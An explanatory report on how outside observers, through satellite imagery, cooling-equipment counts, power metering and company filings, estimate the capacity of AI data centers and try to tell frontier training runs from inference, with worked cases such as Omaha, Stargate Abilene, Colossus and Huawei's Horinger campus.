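# Telling Frontier AI Training Sites from Inference and Cloud Data Centers by Outside Observation

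## Types of data center and what a training run asks of one

A data center is a building, or a group of neighboring buildings, that houses computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use the largest ones for two kinds of work, training and inference. Training sets or adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, and takes days to months. Inference is running the finished model to produce output. A developer could be using a large, windowless building with rows of fans outside to train its next leading model or to serve an existing one to paying users. An observer who can't go inside has to determine which from the structure, its heat, the electricity it draws and the paperwork its owner files.

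Researchers who work on arms-control agreements for AI have a pressing reason to identify training sites from outside, because a treaty that limits training runs is worth little if a party can carry one out unnoticed. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) assume that the inspecting side cannot trust the operator, its staff or any device it controls. Market analysts want to know how much computing capacity each company has and when more will arrive. The research group Epoch AI launched a database of large AI sites, described in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), with investors, policymakers and the public in mind. Some strategists also propose that states deter or disrupt a rival's AI project, which assumes that they can find it.

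### Cloud, inference and training facilities

A conventional cloud data center runs many small, unrelated jobs. Microsoft, in *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter*, gives websites, email and business applications as typical examples. The servers rely mainly on central processing units (CPUs), general-purpose chips that perform calculations largely in sequence, and on disks for storage. They stand in racks, cabinets about two meters tall, and power per rack is the usual measure of a site's density. Meier, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Large Loads*, a report for engineers who plan electricity grids, put a traditional rack at 10–15 kilowatts (kW). Most operators who answered Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2025), in *Global Data Center Survey 2025*, reported that their most common density was still below 10 kW. Ordinary sites are also small by AI standards. In the survey's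 2026 edition, the Uptime Institute (2026) found that only 24% of facilities had 30 megawatts (MW) or more of capacity for computing equipment.

An inference facility holds accelerators, chips specialized for AI computation such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's TPUs or Huawei's Ascend chips. The operator runs many separate copies of a model and adds or removes copies as demand changes. A remote location with cheap power is weak evidence of training, because an inference facility can also be far from its users without adding much delay. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to get from Texas to New York, while a model needs on the order of ten seconds to write a thousand-word answer.

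A training facility holds the same sort of accelerators but connects them in one cluster, a set networked closely enough to work on a single job. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, one network is intended to join hundreds of thousands of Nvidia GPUs. Racks in the Fairwater design draw about 140 kW each, according to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), roughly ten times the traditional figure. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin rack, with 72 GPUs, draws between 190 and 230 kW.

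Rack power thus separates AI from ordinary cloud computing quite well, but it is much less useful for separating training from inference, because operators buy the same racks for both. Hugging Face's *Power, Heat, and Intelligence* (2025), an explainer from a company that hosts AI models, describes the two workloads as running on the same hardware in different configurations, and Microsoft advertises Fairwater for both. Google has gone further than most in designing separate chips. Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs* introduced the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. Yet Google Cloud describes both as supporting every stage of a model's life, and its *Tensor Processing Units* now also lists a TPU 8tx for confidential inference. Even an observer who could identify the chips would learn only what the owner had planned for them, which may differ from their current use. The terms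 "training facility" and "inference facility" therefore best describe what a site is doing at a given time.

### One step of a training run

Developers divide the training of the largest models among many accelerators, because a single accelerator doesn't have enough memory to hold such a model and would take far too long to train it. Training Llama 3 405B, for example, took 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators. In synchronous training, the usual method, all the accelerators finish a step and exchange results before any starts the next.

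A step begins with computation. Each copy of the model, which may span many accelerators, takes its own portion of the training text and predicts each next token (a word or a fragment of one). It compares the predictions with the real text to get a single measure of error, called the loss. It then works backward through the model to calculate the gradient, which has one number for each parameter, showing how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly.

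No copy has seen more than its own portion of the text, so the accelerators next exchange their gradients over the network and average them. Last comes the update. In the simplest version, with N copies of the model, each copy replaces its parameters θ by

θ − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

where g₁ to g_N are the gradients from the N copies and η is a small number that sets how far the parameters move. Every copy began the step with identical parameters and applies an identical update, so all of them end it identical too. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the public internet, describes the whole process as a sequence of global barriers that keep the copies from drifting apart.

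The cycle repeats about once a second in large runs, a rate known as the step cadence. Accelerators draw more power while computing than while exchanging gradients. Because thousands of them do this in sync, the site's total power draw can rise and fall with each step.

*SCOUT* (2026), a paper on locating failures in large training runs, notes that a step run in lockstep goes no faster than its slowest required participant and stops altogether if one drops out. The Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, roughly one every three hours, most of them from faults in GPUs or memory. After such a failure, the operator restarts the job from a saved copy of the model. These constraints explain much of what a developer looks for in a site: fast links among all the accelerators, hardware of one kind so that no part lags behind the rest, and machines that stay available for weeks. None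 of the three is exclusive to training, though. Companies that serve models also value uniform hardware and fast links.

### Reading the prompt and producing tokens

Inference draws power in a different pattern from training, and *The Cost of Context* (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2026) measured its two phases separately. In the first, prompt processing or "prefill", the accelerator reads the user's whole input in parallel. Its arithmetic units are fully busy, so power is high, but the phase is short. In the second, token generation or "decode", the model produces its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. The accelerator spends most of this phase fetching parameters and stored intermediate results from memory. Power is lower, and the phase lasts much longer.

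On an Nvidia A100, an older accelerator, a small Llama model under efficient serving software read a prompt of about 112,000 tokens in 3.5 seconds and used about 1,000 joules. Generating a token then took about 750 times as much energy as reading one. But Ruf and Detyniecki ran one request at a time. Commercial services process many requests together, which spreads the energy used to fetch the parameters across them and should narrow the gap.

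The serving software also adds requests to the batch and removes finished ones at every step, and separate copies of the AI model are not synchronized with each other. In Kimpson and colleagues' model of a data center, token generation therefore spreads its power fluctuations over a wide band of frequencies, while synchronous training concentrates them near a single frequency. The wide spread follows from how serving software schedules its work, but the researchers chose the size of the fluctuations and did not measure it at a real site. Over longer periods, the load from public inference rises and falls with user activity through the day and week, whereas a training run continues through the night.

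### Reinforcement learning

Training and inference overlap because much of training is now reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and an update makes the better ones more likely. The updated model then produces the next set of attempts. The model has to generate tokens to attempt a mathematics problem or a programming task, so the developer runs inference inside the training loop, using the same software that serves users.

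In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues found that generation took 49% of the average step in their own tests and 58% when the model reasoned at greater length. Earlier measurements they collected range from about 70% to over 90%. The share depends heavily on answer length, so no one figure holds for every run. *Jet-RL* (2026) divides each step into token generation, prompt processing and ordinary training, after which the system copies the new parameters back into the inference software.

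Generating attempts for training differs from serving the public in that no outside user is waiting. In the synchronous form of the method, the update also has to wait for the slowest attempts, which leaves some accelerators idle near the end of each round. Developers can reduce that idle time by letting generation and updating overlap. Because generation is part of this kind of training, proof that a site is producing tokens does not rule out training, and a site could spend most of its hours on what looks like inference in the middle of an important training run.

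### Power and computing capacity

Two quantities describe how much electricity a site uses. IT power is what the computing equipment alone draws. Facility power adds cooling, losses in power conversion and other overheads, and it is the quantity that a meter on the grid connection registers. Their ratio is power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

PUE = facility power / IT power

A PUE of 1 would mean no overhead. The industry average was 1.52 in 2026, according to Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026), but new large facilities routinely report 1.3 or less. These are annual averages, whereas Epoch AI's *Methodology* sizes a site using "peak PUE", the ratio at full capacity, with defaults of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. Some of the IT power also goes to the servers' CPUs, memory and network equipment instead of the GPUs. For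 a site with Nvidia's GB200 hardware and a peak PUE of 1.4, Epoch AI multiplies the overheads to get 2.44 watts at the grid connection for each watt that reaches a GPU.

Accelerators differ so much that computing capacity needs its own unit, the H100-equivalent, which is the capacity of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI calculates a site's H100-equivalents by adding up the peak rates at which its accelerators can perform 8-bit arithmetic and dividing the total by the H100's rate, about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.

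If a meter reads 1,070 MW at a site running at full capacity with a PUE of 1.3, the IT power is 1,070 / 1.3, or about 823 MW. To convert that to computing capacity, the observer has to know which chips the site uses. Epoch AI credits Stargate Abilene, an Oracle site in Texas that OpenAI uses, with 824 MW of IT power and 1.019 million H100-equivalents, or about 809 watts for each. At that rate, the metered site has roughly a million H100-equivalents. New Carlisle, the Indiana site where Amazon provides capacity to Anthropic, has 1,037 MW but only 818,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1,270 watts for each. At that rate, the metered site has about 650,000. An observer who knows the power exactly but assumes the wrong chips can therefore overestimate computing capacity by more than half.

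Capacity is also only an upper limit on what a site is doing. Epoch AI estimates that average power use is 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. A site on the scale of Abilene has the capacity of more than sixty clusters like the one that trained Llama 3 405B, so it could train one model, serve another and rent out the rest of its capacity at the same time.

### Eight questions

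Determining whether a site is training a frontier model involves answering eight smaller questions, given here roughly in order of increasing difficulty. The comparison covers three observers: a satellite operator, the grid company that supplies the site, and an inspector allowed by an agreement to attach a power meter.

1. Is the building a data center? A satellite operator can usually settle this. Epoch AI looks for outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation, which in combination distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or a factory.

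2. Is it for AI? Dense racks need heavy cooling, which tends to spill out around the building or onto its roof, so the satellite operator often has a good indication here as well. The absence of such equipment proves less: Amazon's standard buildings show no obvious fans outside and can still house tens of thousands of its Trainium accelerators.

3. How large is it? The cooling equipment gives the satellite operator an estimate. The grid company has a better one, since it has to provide the connection, but Meier and colleagues point out that data center owners rarely disclose how their load behaves.

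4. Is it running? A finished shell may stand empty for months while the chips arrive. The grid company knows from its meters, and outsiders can look for heat, as Epoch AI sometimes does with thermal images taken from drones.

5. Does it work as one cluster? Epoch AI will count buildings up to about 10 km apart as one data center, whether or not a network joins them, so a large capacity figure leaves this open. Satellite images show at most the shape and spacing of the buildings. An inspector with meters on several buildings could check whether their power follows a common step cadence.

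6. Who is the tenant, the organization that uses the capacity? It may own neither the building nor the chips. None of the three observers' instruments can supply a name, and the contracts that could are often secret. The evidence here comes mostly from documents and company statements.

7. Is the site training now? This is the inspector's question. The method of Kimpson and colleagues needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second, and they have tested it only on simulated data. It also detects a regular cycle in the power, which other machinery could produce. A grid company with fast enough instruments might manage the same: the utility Dominion Energy traced an oscillation of about 14.7 cycles per second in Northern Virginia to a single data center campus, as Mughees and colleagues recount.

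8. Is this the decisive training run, the one that will produce the developer's next leading model? Training by itself is commonplace. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) draws on records of 778,135 language-model training jobs over three months at that one company, including small runs that only tested a change to the method. A meter might pick out the largest job on a site, but size alone does not reveal whether the developer means to release the result or is running an expensive experiment. For that, an observer needs to know something of the developer's plans.

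## Estimating size and type from satellite images

Satellite images help mainly with three of the eight questions: whether a building is a data center, whether it is for AI, and how large it is. The answers all depend on heat, because nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. Removing it from the building takes a great deal of equipment, most of which stands outdoors, where a satellite can photograph it. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, explained that his group concentrates on cooling because it often has little other information about a site's power.

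### Recognizing an AI data center

The cooling units, backup generators and substation that Epoch AI looks for each have a recognizable shape. Cooling units are rectangular, with fans on top that sometimes appear only as dark holes. Backup generators stand in evenly spaced rows beside the building. They look like plain containers without fans, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a 2026 study that includes a guide to these features. Some sites also get their main power from gas turbines, which are larger than the generators and have round exhaust stacks. A substation in the United States is usually an open gray lot with transformers, steel frames and cables. In China and the United Arab Emirates it may be in its own building, so an analyst who knows only American sites could miss it.

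A warehouse can have the same large footprint and flat, pale roof as a data hall, but it has trucks and loading areas along its edges instead of generators and cooling equipment. A factory may also have a substation and cooling towers, so analysts want to see generators, cooling equipment and a substation together. The shape of the building is a poor guide. Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, for example, combines weatherproof tents, space in other companies' data centers and Meta's traditional buildings, according to 404 Media.

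What an analyst can see depends on the resolution of the image. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images with ten-meter pixels, which are sharp enough to show when a developer clears land and puts up a roof. The Federation of American Scientists recommends pixels of 50 centimeters or less for recognizing equipment, and counting the small fans on a cooling unit requires pixels of about 30 centimeters. A recent commercial image of that quality costs hundreds to several thousand dollars.

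Analysts seldom find a site by scanning images alone. Epoch AI starts from news reports, company announcements and other databases. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers looked there for recently cleared land and compared the buildings on it with Amazon buildings they had already identified in Indiana. They sometimes find sites by chance, as when they were searching for one part of Prometheus and found Amazon and Microsoft sites in the same business park. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that ordinary satellite images are suitable for finding unknown data centers, because the buildings can look too generic.

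It is harder to tell an AI data center from an older cloud building than to tell either from a warehouse, because cloud buildings also have generators, a substation and some cooling. But a rack of recent accelerators draws about ten times as much power as a traditional rack, so an AI building has to remove much more heat for its size. Even so, Scher and Thiergart thought satellite images were unlikely to distinguish the two types (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2025).

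Their doubt is reasonable for a site of moderate size, because heat per square meter varies a lot even among AI facilities. The developer Khazna announced a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, as optimized for AI, with 100 MW on 100,000 square meters, or 1 kW per square meter. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) assumes that 10 MW of accelerators fits in about 2,000 square meters, which is five times as dense, although the two figures may not count the same kind of area. There is less reason to doubt the identification of a new site with several hundred megawatts of cooling, since few conventional facilities have nearly that much. Even there, analysts rely partly on knowing who owns the building and when it opened.

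### From a count of fans to computing capacity

Epoch AI's method for estimating size begins with the type of cooling, because similar-looking fans can remove very different amounts of heat.

| Equipment | How it gets rid of heat | What an image shows |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling tower | Evaporates part of the water that carries the heat | Rows or blocks of large round fan openings, several meters across |
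| Air-cooled chiller | Cools water by refrigeration and blows outside air over the hot coils | Boxes with a grid of small fans on top |
| Dry cooler or air-cooled condenser | Blows outside air over closed coils, without evaporation | Arrays of fans that can look like cooling towers |
| Direct outside air | Draws outside air through the building | Little or no equipment outside |

The analyst then counts the cooling units and the fans on each, and measures the fans if they are large. Epoch AI collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and found that a unit's cooling capacity correlates closely with the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor space. Its model uses those relationships to estimate the capacity of one unit, which the analyst multiplies by the number of units to estimate the capacity of the whole site.

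This total is higher than IT power, because power supplies and lighting also give off heat. Epoch AI corrects for that by dividing by a "cooling overhead":

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Multiplying IT power by the peak PUE then gives facility power.

Because no image shows what is inside the racks, Epoch AI infers the type of chip from what the owner was buying about three months before the site opened. For a Google site that opened in early 2026, for example, it assumes a mixture of two generations of Google's TPUs. The number of chips is then

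Chips = IT power / (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead accounts for the CPUs, memory and network equipment inside the AI servers. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, accounts for computing equipment outside those servers. For Nvidia's GB200 hardware, the product of the two overheads is about 1.74. The last step converts the chips to H100-equivalents.

The first building at Stargate Abilene, for example, has 103 MW of IT power. Nvidia rates each GPU in its GB200 hardware at about 1.2 kW, so the building can power 103,000 / (1.2 × 1.74), or about 49,000, of these GPUs. Each has about 2.5 times the capacity of an H100, for a total of roughly 125,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives 127,000.

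When a company has disclosed how many chips it installed, the calculation can run in the other direction:

IT power = chips × server power per chip × 1.14

Epoch AI trusts this more than an estimate from cooling, but it seldom has the information.

Converting to H100-equivalents requires assuming that the site is for AI. If an analyst mistook a large conventional cloud building for an AI site, the formula would still give a high estimate, so a high estimate is no evidence that the accelerators exist.

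### The worked example from Omaha

Epoch AI illustrates the cooling model with a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska. An image of the building shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI reports that its model gives them a total capacity of 210.5 MW, and checks this against a permit document that puts the flow of water through the towers at 144,480 gallons per minute (gpm). By the industry's standard conversion, 3 gpm corresponds to one cooling tower ton, and one ton is 4,396 watts of heat:

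144,480 / 3 = 48,160 tons

48,160 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

The model and the permit agree to within 1%, but the comparison is flawed because the permit's total flow of 144,480 gpm covers two buildings. NDEE's *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025), a draft that Nebraska's environment department prepared for Westwood Solutions, lists 14 towers across the two buildings, each tower with two cells and each cell with a flow of 5,160 gpm. A single building with seven towers has half the total flow, or about 106 MW of cooling.

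Either the model overestimated the building by a factor of two, or 210.5 MW was its estimate for both buildings and Epoch AI described it wrongly. The second explanation fits the other evidence much better. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts each building's IT power at 79 MW. With 106 MW of cooling per building, that implies a cooling overhead of 1.34. This is somewhat high, since Epoch AI normally assigns Google a peak PUE of 1.2, but spare cooling would explain it. With 210.5 MW per building, the overhead would be an implausible 2.7.

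The generators provide another check. The fact sheet lists 81 large emergency engines for the two buildings, with a maximum fuel input equivalent to about 590 MW of heat. If the engines convert 40% of that to electricity, as large diesel generators typically do, they can supply about 235 MW. That would be enough for two buildings with 79 MW of IT power each, which would need around 190 MW at a peak PUE of 1.2, but far too little for two buildings that each needed 210 MW of cooling. The cooling model was therefore probably very accurate at Omaha, and the factor-of-two discrepancy came from matching the wrong number of buildings to the permit.

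### How far off the estimates are

A cooling unit can remove between half and twice as much heat as Epoch AI's model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. Where Epoch AI had another figure to compare with, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, the model's estimates were closer, at 77% to 118% of that figure. But Epoch AI adjusted the model to fit these same cases after finding larger errors at first, so the model would probably be less accurate at a new site.

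In a separate analysis, Epoch AI concluded more cautiously that any given estimate of IT power has an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 MW, that means an 80% chance that the true value is between 71 and 140 MW. This is accurate enough to tell a 100 MW site from a 500 MW one, but not to check whether a site complies with a limit of 110 MW.

Combining several kinds of evidence narrows the range somewhat. Epoch AI had six estimates of facility power per building at Abilene, some from direct reports of the site's power and others from the cooling and chip models. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. For all eight buildings together, the range would be 1.1 to 1.5 GW.

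In September 2026, Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW, or 103 MW each. This exactly matches the IT power that Epoch AI had listed, but Crusoe, the company developing the site, had already reported the same figure. The match therefore mostly shows that Oracle and Crusoe agree, and is weaker evidence for the cooling model.

Colossus 2, a Memphis site owned by xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, is a better test. A September 2025 image showed 121 air-cooled chillers, enough for about 200 MW by Epoch AI's estimate. SpaceX later disclosed in a securities filing that the site's first cluster had about 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* takes this to mean the power of the AI servers alone. On that reading, multiplying by the usual 1.14 to account for other IT equipment gives 239 MW of IT power, so the chiller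 estimate was about 16% too low.

The filing also described later expansions that would bring the site to about 946 MW, calculated the same way. Epoch AI estimated from the cooling equipment that the site could support around 850 MW in June 2026, 10% less than the filing's figure. It also had an estimate of 900 MW based on the turbines that supply the site. These are good results for a count of outdoor equipment, though Epoch AI already had the filing when it wrote up the comparison.

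The worst published error came from misidentifying the cooling equipment. When Epoch AI first analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it mistook the fans for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW. It realized this was unrealistic for a building of that size, and later learned the equipment was air-cooled. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now gives the first building 369 MW of IT power, about a quarter of the original figure.

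The difference between the two cooling systems can explain the size of the error. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center* reports that 172 fans, each 20 feet (6.1 meters) across, cool the water at Fairwater. Lockwood, who publishes technical notes on large computer systems, describes the fans as sitting in two "fins" attached to the cooling plant. At Omaha, the permit implies about 7.6 MW of cooling per fan. At that rate, 172 fans would remove 1.3 GW of heat, and slightly larger fans would bring the total close to Epoch AI's 1.5 GW. But the Omaha towers evaporate water, which absorbs a lot of heat, while Fairwater's fans only blow air over closed coils. If all 172 fans serve the first building, each supports only about 2 MW of computing equipment.

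Epoch AI caught the mistake because the result was absurd. If the same mistake had occurred at a site with fewer fans, the estimate might have looked believable. The corrected figure depends on company disclosures and regulatory filings, so it doesn't show that an analyst could have reached it from the image alone.

Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious outdoor fans for the model to count. New Carlisle, the largest site in the database by IT power, uses this design. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* lists the cooling type as unknown and estimates the site's IT power from permits, the efficiency of Amazon's chips and press reports. In October 2025, the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 of its Trainium2 chips were running there, which Epoch AI found consistent with the seven buildings it believed were in use. The images still help to date each building,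 but most of the information about power comes from other sources. Epoch AI expects Amazon's design to become less practical as racks draw more power, which would make future sites easier to measure.

### Checking what companies announce

An estimate with a wide margin of error can still show that a claim is exaggerated. In January 2026, Musk described Colossus 2 as a gigawatt site, but Epoch AI analyzed an image and found only about 350 MW of cooling, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Even if that estimate was too low by a factor of 1.4, the site had at most 490 MW. Epoch AI did not estimate the site at more than 900 MW until June.

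The Federation of American Scientists made a similar comparison at Ajman, using images of construction from May 2024 to November 2025. Khazna announced on October 15, 2024 that it had broken ground. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows disturbed earth within the site's outline, so the announcement was accurate. In April 2025 the company reported that the steel structures were complete. An image from 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and metal framing was still missing from the eastern end in August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but the building was clearly well behind what most readers would have understood.

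The opening date slipped as well. In October 2024 the company expected to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, although most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. By April 2025 it expected to finish the first phase in December 2026. Anyone relying on the original announcement would have counted 100 MW of capacity more than a year too early.

In images taken before the roof goes on, the foundations can also indicate where the rows of racks will stand. The Federation suggests that analysts could use this to estimate the capacity of the finished hall, but it did not test the idea at Ajman.

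The Federation's other case was xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, which was already running. An image from October 2025 shows three substations. The local utility had published the capacity of two of them, 8 MW and 150 MW. The third was about as large as the 150 MW substation, so the Federation inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. This estimate matched the utility's announced plans to deliver another 150 MW to the site. But it depended on a published figure for a similar substation nearby, which analysts can't expect to have at most sites.

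Aerial photographs also revealed a breach of the site's permits. xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines in Memphis, but photographs taken from an airplane in the spring of 2025 showed 35. A good satellite image would have been enough to count them. By October, a satellite image showed 12 turbines, within the limit of 15 permanent ones that the authorities had approved in the meantime.

The study reports that Epoch AI's method gives a total power of about 200 to 500 MW for the site, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* now estimates IT power at 340 MW, using company disclosures and regulatory filings as well as the cooling model.

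Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI computing resources, argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips in a data center, their type or the power they use. The Federation accepts that images can't show chips, but considers them valuable for following construction and roughly estimating capacity. Later evidence supports Heim and Pilz on chips, whose number and type analysts still infer from purchases and company statements. They look too pessimistic about power, at least for large sites with visible cooling.

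### Sites that nobody has announced

An inspector enforcing a treaty would also want to find sites that have never appeared in the news. This would mean searching huge numbers of buildings, so the inspector would need to automate at least the first pass. The Federation regards automated detection as largely conceptual for now, but one small experiment suggests that it could work for large sites. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program that recognizes data centers in satellite images, identified every facility above 10 MW in its sample. It missed all four below that size (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW), one of which was a small university cluster.

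A cutoff around 5 to 10 MW is plausible because cooling towers only make economic sense above roughly that size. A 10 MW facility with a row of them is also unusually small for a building with cooling towers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A 1 MW data center is more likely to use air-cooled chillers, which are also common on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets.

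The sample is too small to show exactly where detection starts to fail. It includes no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the limit could be anywhere in that range. The perfect score above 10 MW is not conclusive either, because a program that misses one large site in ten would still have a 12% chance of finding all 20. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

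They do not report how often the program mistakes other buildings for data centers, which would matter just as much in a real search. If it wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce a thousand false leads. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, so the false leads could outnumber the real sites, and someone would have to examine each one.

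Epoch AI's database shows roughly how much analysts have found without such a search. When it launched in November 2025, it covered 13 sites in the United States, which Epoch AI then estimated had about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. It now covers 96 sites with a total of 15.1 GW of IT power. Epoch AI put the database's share of world capacity at 46% on December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites are American, but Epoch AI is expanding its coverage abroad and in November published a report on Huawei's Horinger campus in China.

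Epoch AI's database is missing about half of the world's AI computing capacity, though the share could be anywhere from 20% to 70%. The missing sites may still be visible in satellite images. Epoch AI gives priority to the largest sites and to those that opened in 2024 or later, and it has not yet listed many sites below 100 MW. Because of these gaps, an observer can't use the database to rule out a training run at an unlisted site.

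### Why the images don't separate training from inference

These methods do not depend on what the accelerators are computing, because engineers have to provide enough cooling for the racks at full load whatever the workload. Two buildings with the same chips, one training a model and the other serving users, could have identical chillers, generators and substations. Epoch AI does not try to separate the two uses, and counts a site as an AI data center whether developers use it to experiment on, train or deploy models.

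Colossus 1 shows how little the outside of a building changes with its use. The Federation described it as one of the largest AI training clusters in operation. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to take over the site's entire computing capacity. Anthropic could train models there, serve its customers or do both, and would need the same cooling in each case. Colossus 2 is even harder to classify because, according to Epoch AI, Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceX's own AI division all use it. An image of the chillers can't show how much of the capacity each user has or what they are doing with it.

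Size can still rule some sites out. The 16,000 accelerators that trained Llama 3 405B would need roughly 16 MW at the rate Koopmanschap and Barten use, 10 MW per 10,000 accelerators. A 1.6 MW site could power only 1,600 accelerators, which would take about a year and a half to do the work that 16,000 do in 54 days, so an observer could reasonably rule it out for a comparable run. A site with many hundreds of megawatts could support a frontier training run, but it could equally be used to serve a popular model.

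Ruling out sites by size also assumes that the run takes place in one location. Epoch AI projected in November 2025 that the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents. No site in its database has half that many today. A developer would need either a much larger site or several sites working together, and an analyst who examined one of those several sites alone could judge it too small for the run.

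## Telling from heat and vapour whether a site is running

The number of cooling units indicates how much computing a building could support, but not whether the building is running. Analysts check for that by looking for moving fans and other signs of activity in ordinary satellite photographs, and for warm equipment in thermal images. Both can show that a building is in use, but it is much harder to tell from them how heavily the computers are being used, which weakens the idea that steady heat could identify a training site.

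### Fans, vapor, cars and turbines

Many imaging satellites record red, green and blue light a fraction of a second apart and combine the three into one picture. Stationary objects line up, but a turning fan blade is in a slightly different place in each color and leaves colored fringes. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) calls these fringes "ghosts" and uses them as evidence that a building's cooling is on.

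The fringes don't show how fast a fan is spinning. The Federation of American Scientists lists unknown fan speed as one reason that cooling equipment is a better guide to a site's capacity than to its actual energy use. A fan may also be turning because engineers are testing the cooling before the servers arrive.

A cooling tower blows out warm, damp air. In cold weather some of the water condenses into a visible cloud, but on a hot, dry day a tower at full load may produce no visible cloud. The lack of a cloud is therefore weak evidence that a tower is off, unless the air is cold or a similar tower nearby is producing one. This sign doesn't work at sites that rely on dry coolers or air-cooled chillers.

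Parked cars are even weaker evidence. They show that people are probably on site, but those people could be construction workers or technicians installing the racks.

Some sites have their own gas turbines, and an analyst can check whether the owner has finished connecting them. At Colossus 2, an image from September 8, 2025 showed several turbines in place but not fully connected. By October 19 they looked connected, with little construction around them, and Epoch AI dates the site's first computing cluster to that day. Epoch AI also had posts by Musk that supported the timing and a company filing that gave the cluster's size. Connected turbines alone would have shown only that the site was ready to receive power.

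### Huawei's Horinger campus

Epoch AI relied on several of these signs at a campus in Inner Mongolia where Huawei runs its own Ascend accelerators. According to its *Huawei Horinger*, land clearing began in October 2023 in three zones, called West, South and North. All three now have nearly identical three-story buildings, but the cooling differs greatly. In an image from August 18, 2026, one building in the North zone has three cooling towers and a few small chillers on its roof, and another has no cooling equipment that analysts could see. The buildings in the South zone have many more towers and chillers.

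Cottier and Bye concluded that the North zone was unlikely to house powerful AI chips, which would need far more cooling. They also checked that the cooling equipment had not changed for at least six months, which makes it less likely that the zone was waiting for a delivery. The comparison is unusually good because the buildings share an owner, a design and a climate. Ordinary cloud servers could still be running in the North zone, since they need much less cooling.

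Epoch AI dated each building in the West and South zones separately. It required the building to look complete from outside and then looked for signs of use.

| Building | Last report before operation | First image judged to show operation | Signs of use | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (West) | February 24, 2025: structure complete | June 11, 2025 | Colored fringes on some fans | 42 MW |
| 4 (South) | March 5, 2026: crane over the building, no vapor | May 12, 2026 | Colored fringes, parked cars | 45 MW |
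| 5 (South) | May 12, 2026: almost complete | August 18, 2026 | Colored fringes on some fans | 83 MW |
| 2 (West) | June 7, 2026: complete, with construction equipment nearby | None so far | None so far | 46 MW |

Epoch AI uses the date of the image as the start date, although the building may have started earlier. Building 5 could have started running at any time in the 98 days between the May and August images. The gap for Building 1 is 107 days.

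On March 5, 2026, Building 1 appeared to have vapor above some of its towers, while Building 4 had none. The two buildings are on the same campus and presumably had much the same weather, so this comparison is better evidence than a lack of vapor alone. Epoch AI also took the crane as a sign that Building 4 was not yet at full capacity. Building 4's structure had been complete, except for several cooling towers, since February 2025, more than 14 months before the first image that Epoch AI accepted as showing operation. Assuming that the building started running when its structure was finished would therefore have been wrong by over a year.

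Building 2 has no observed start date. A local government announcement reported a "completion acceptance filing" around September 23, 2026. Epoch AI added three months for installing servers and estimated that the building would start on December 22.

The power figures also depend on a number that no satellite can supply. From the cooling equipment, Cottier and Bye estimated 286 MW of IT power capacity for the four buildings, but the total in Epoch AI's directory is 216 MW. The directory multiplies capacity by a reported rack occupancy rate of about 76%:

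286 MW × 0.76 ≈ 217 MW

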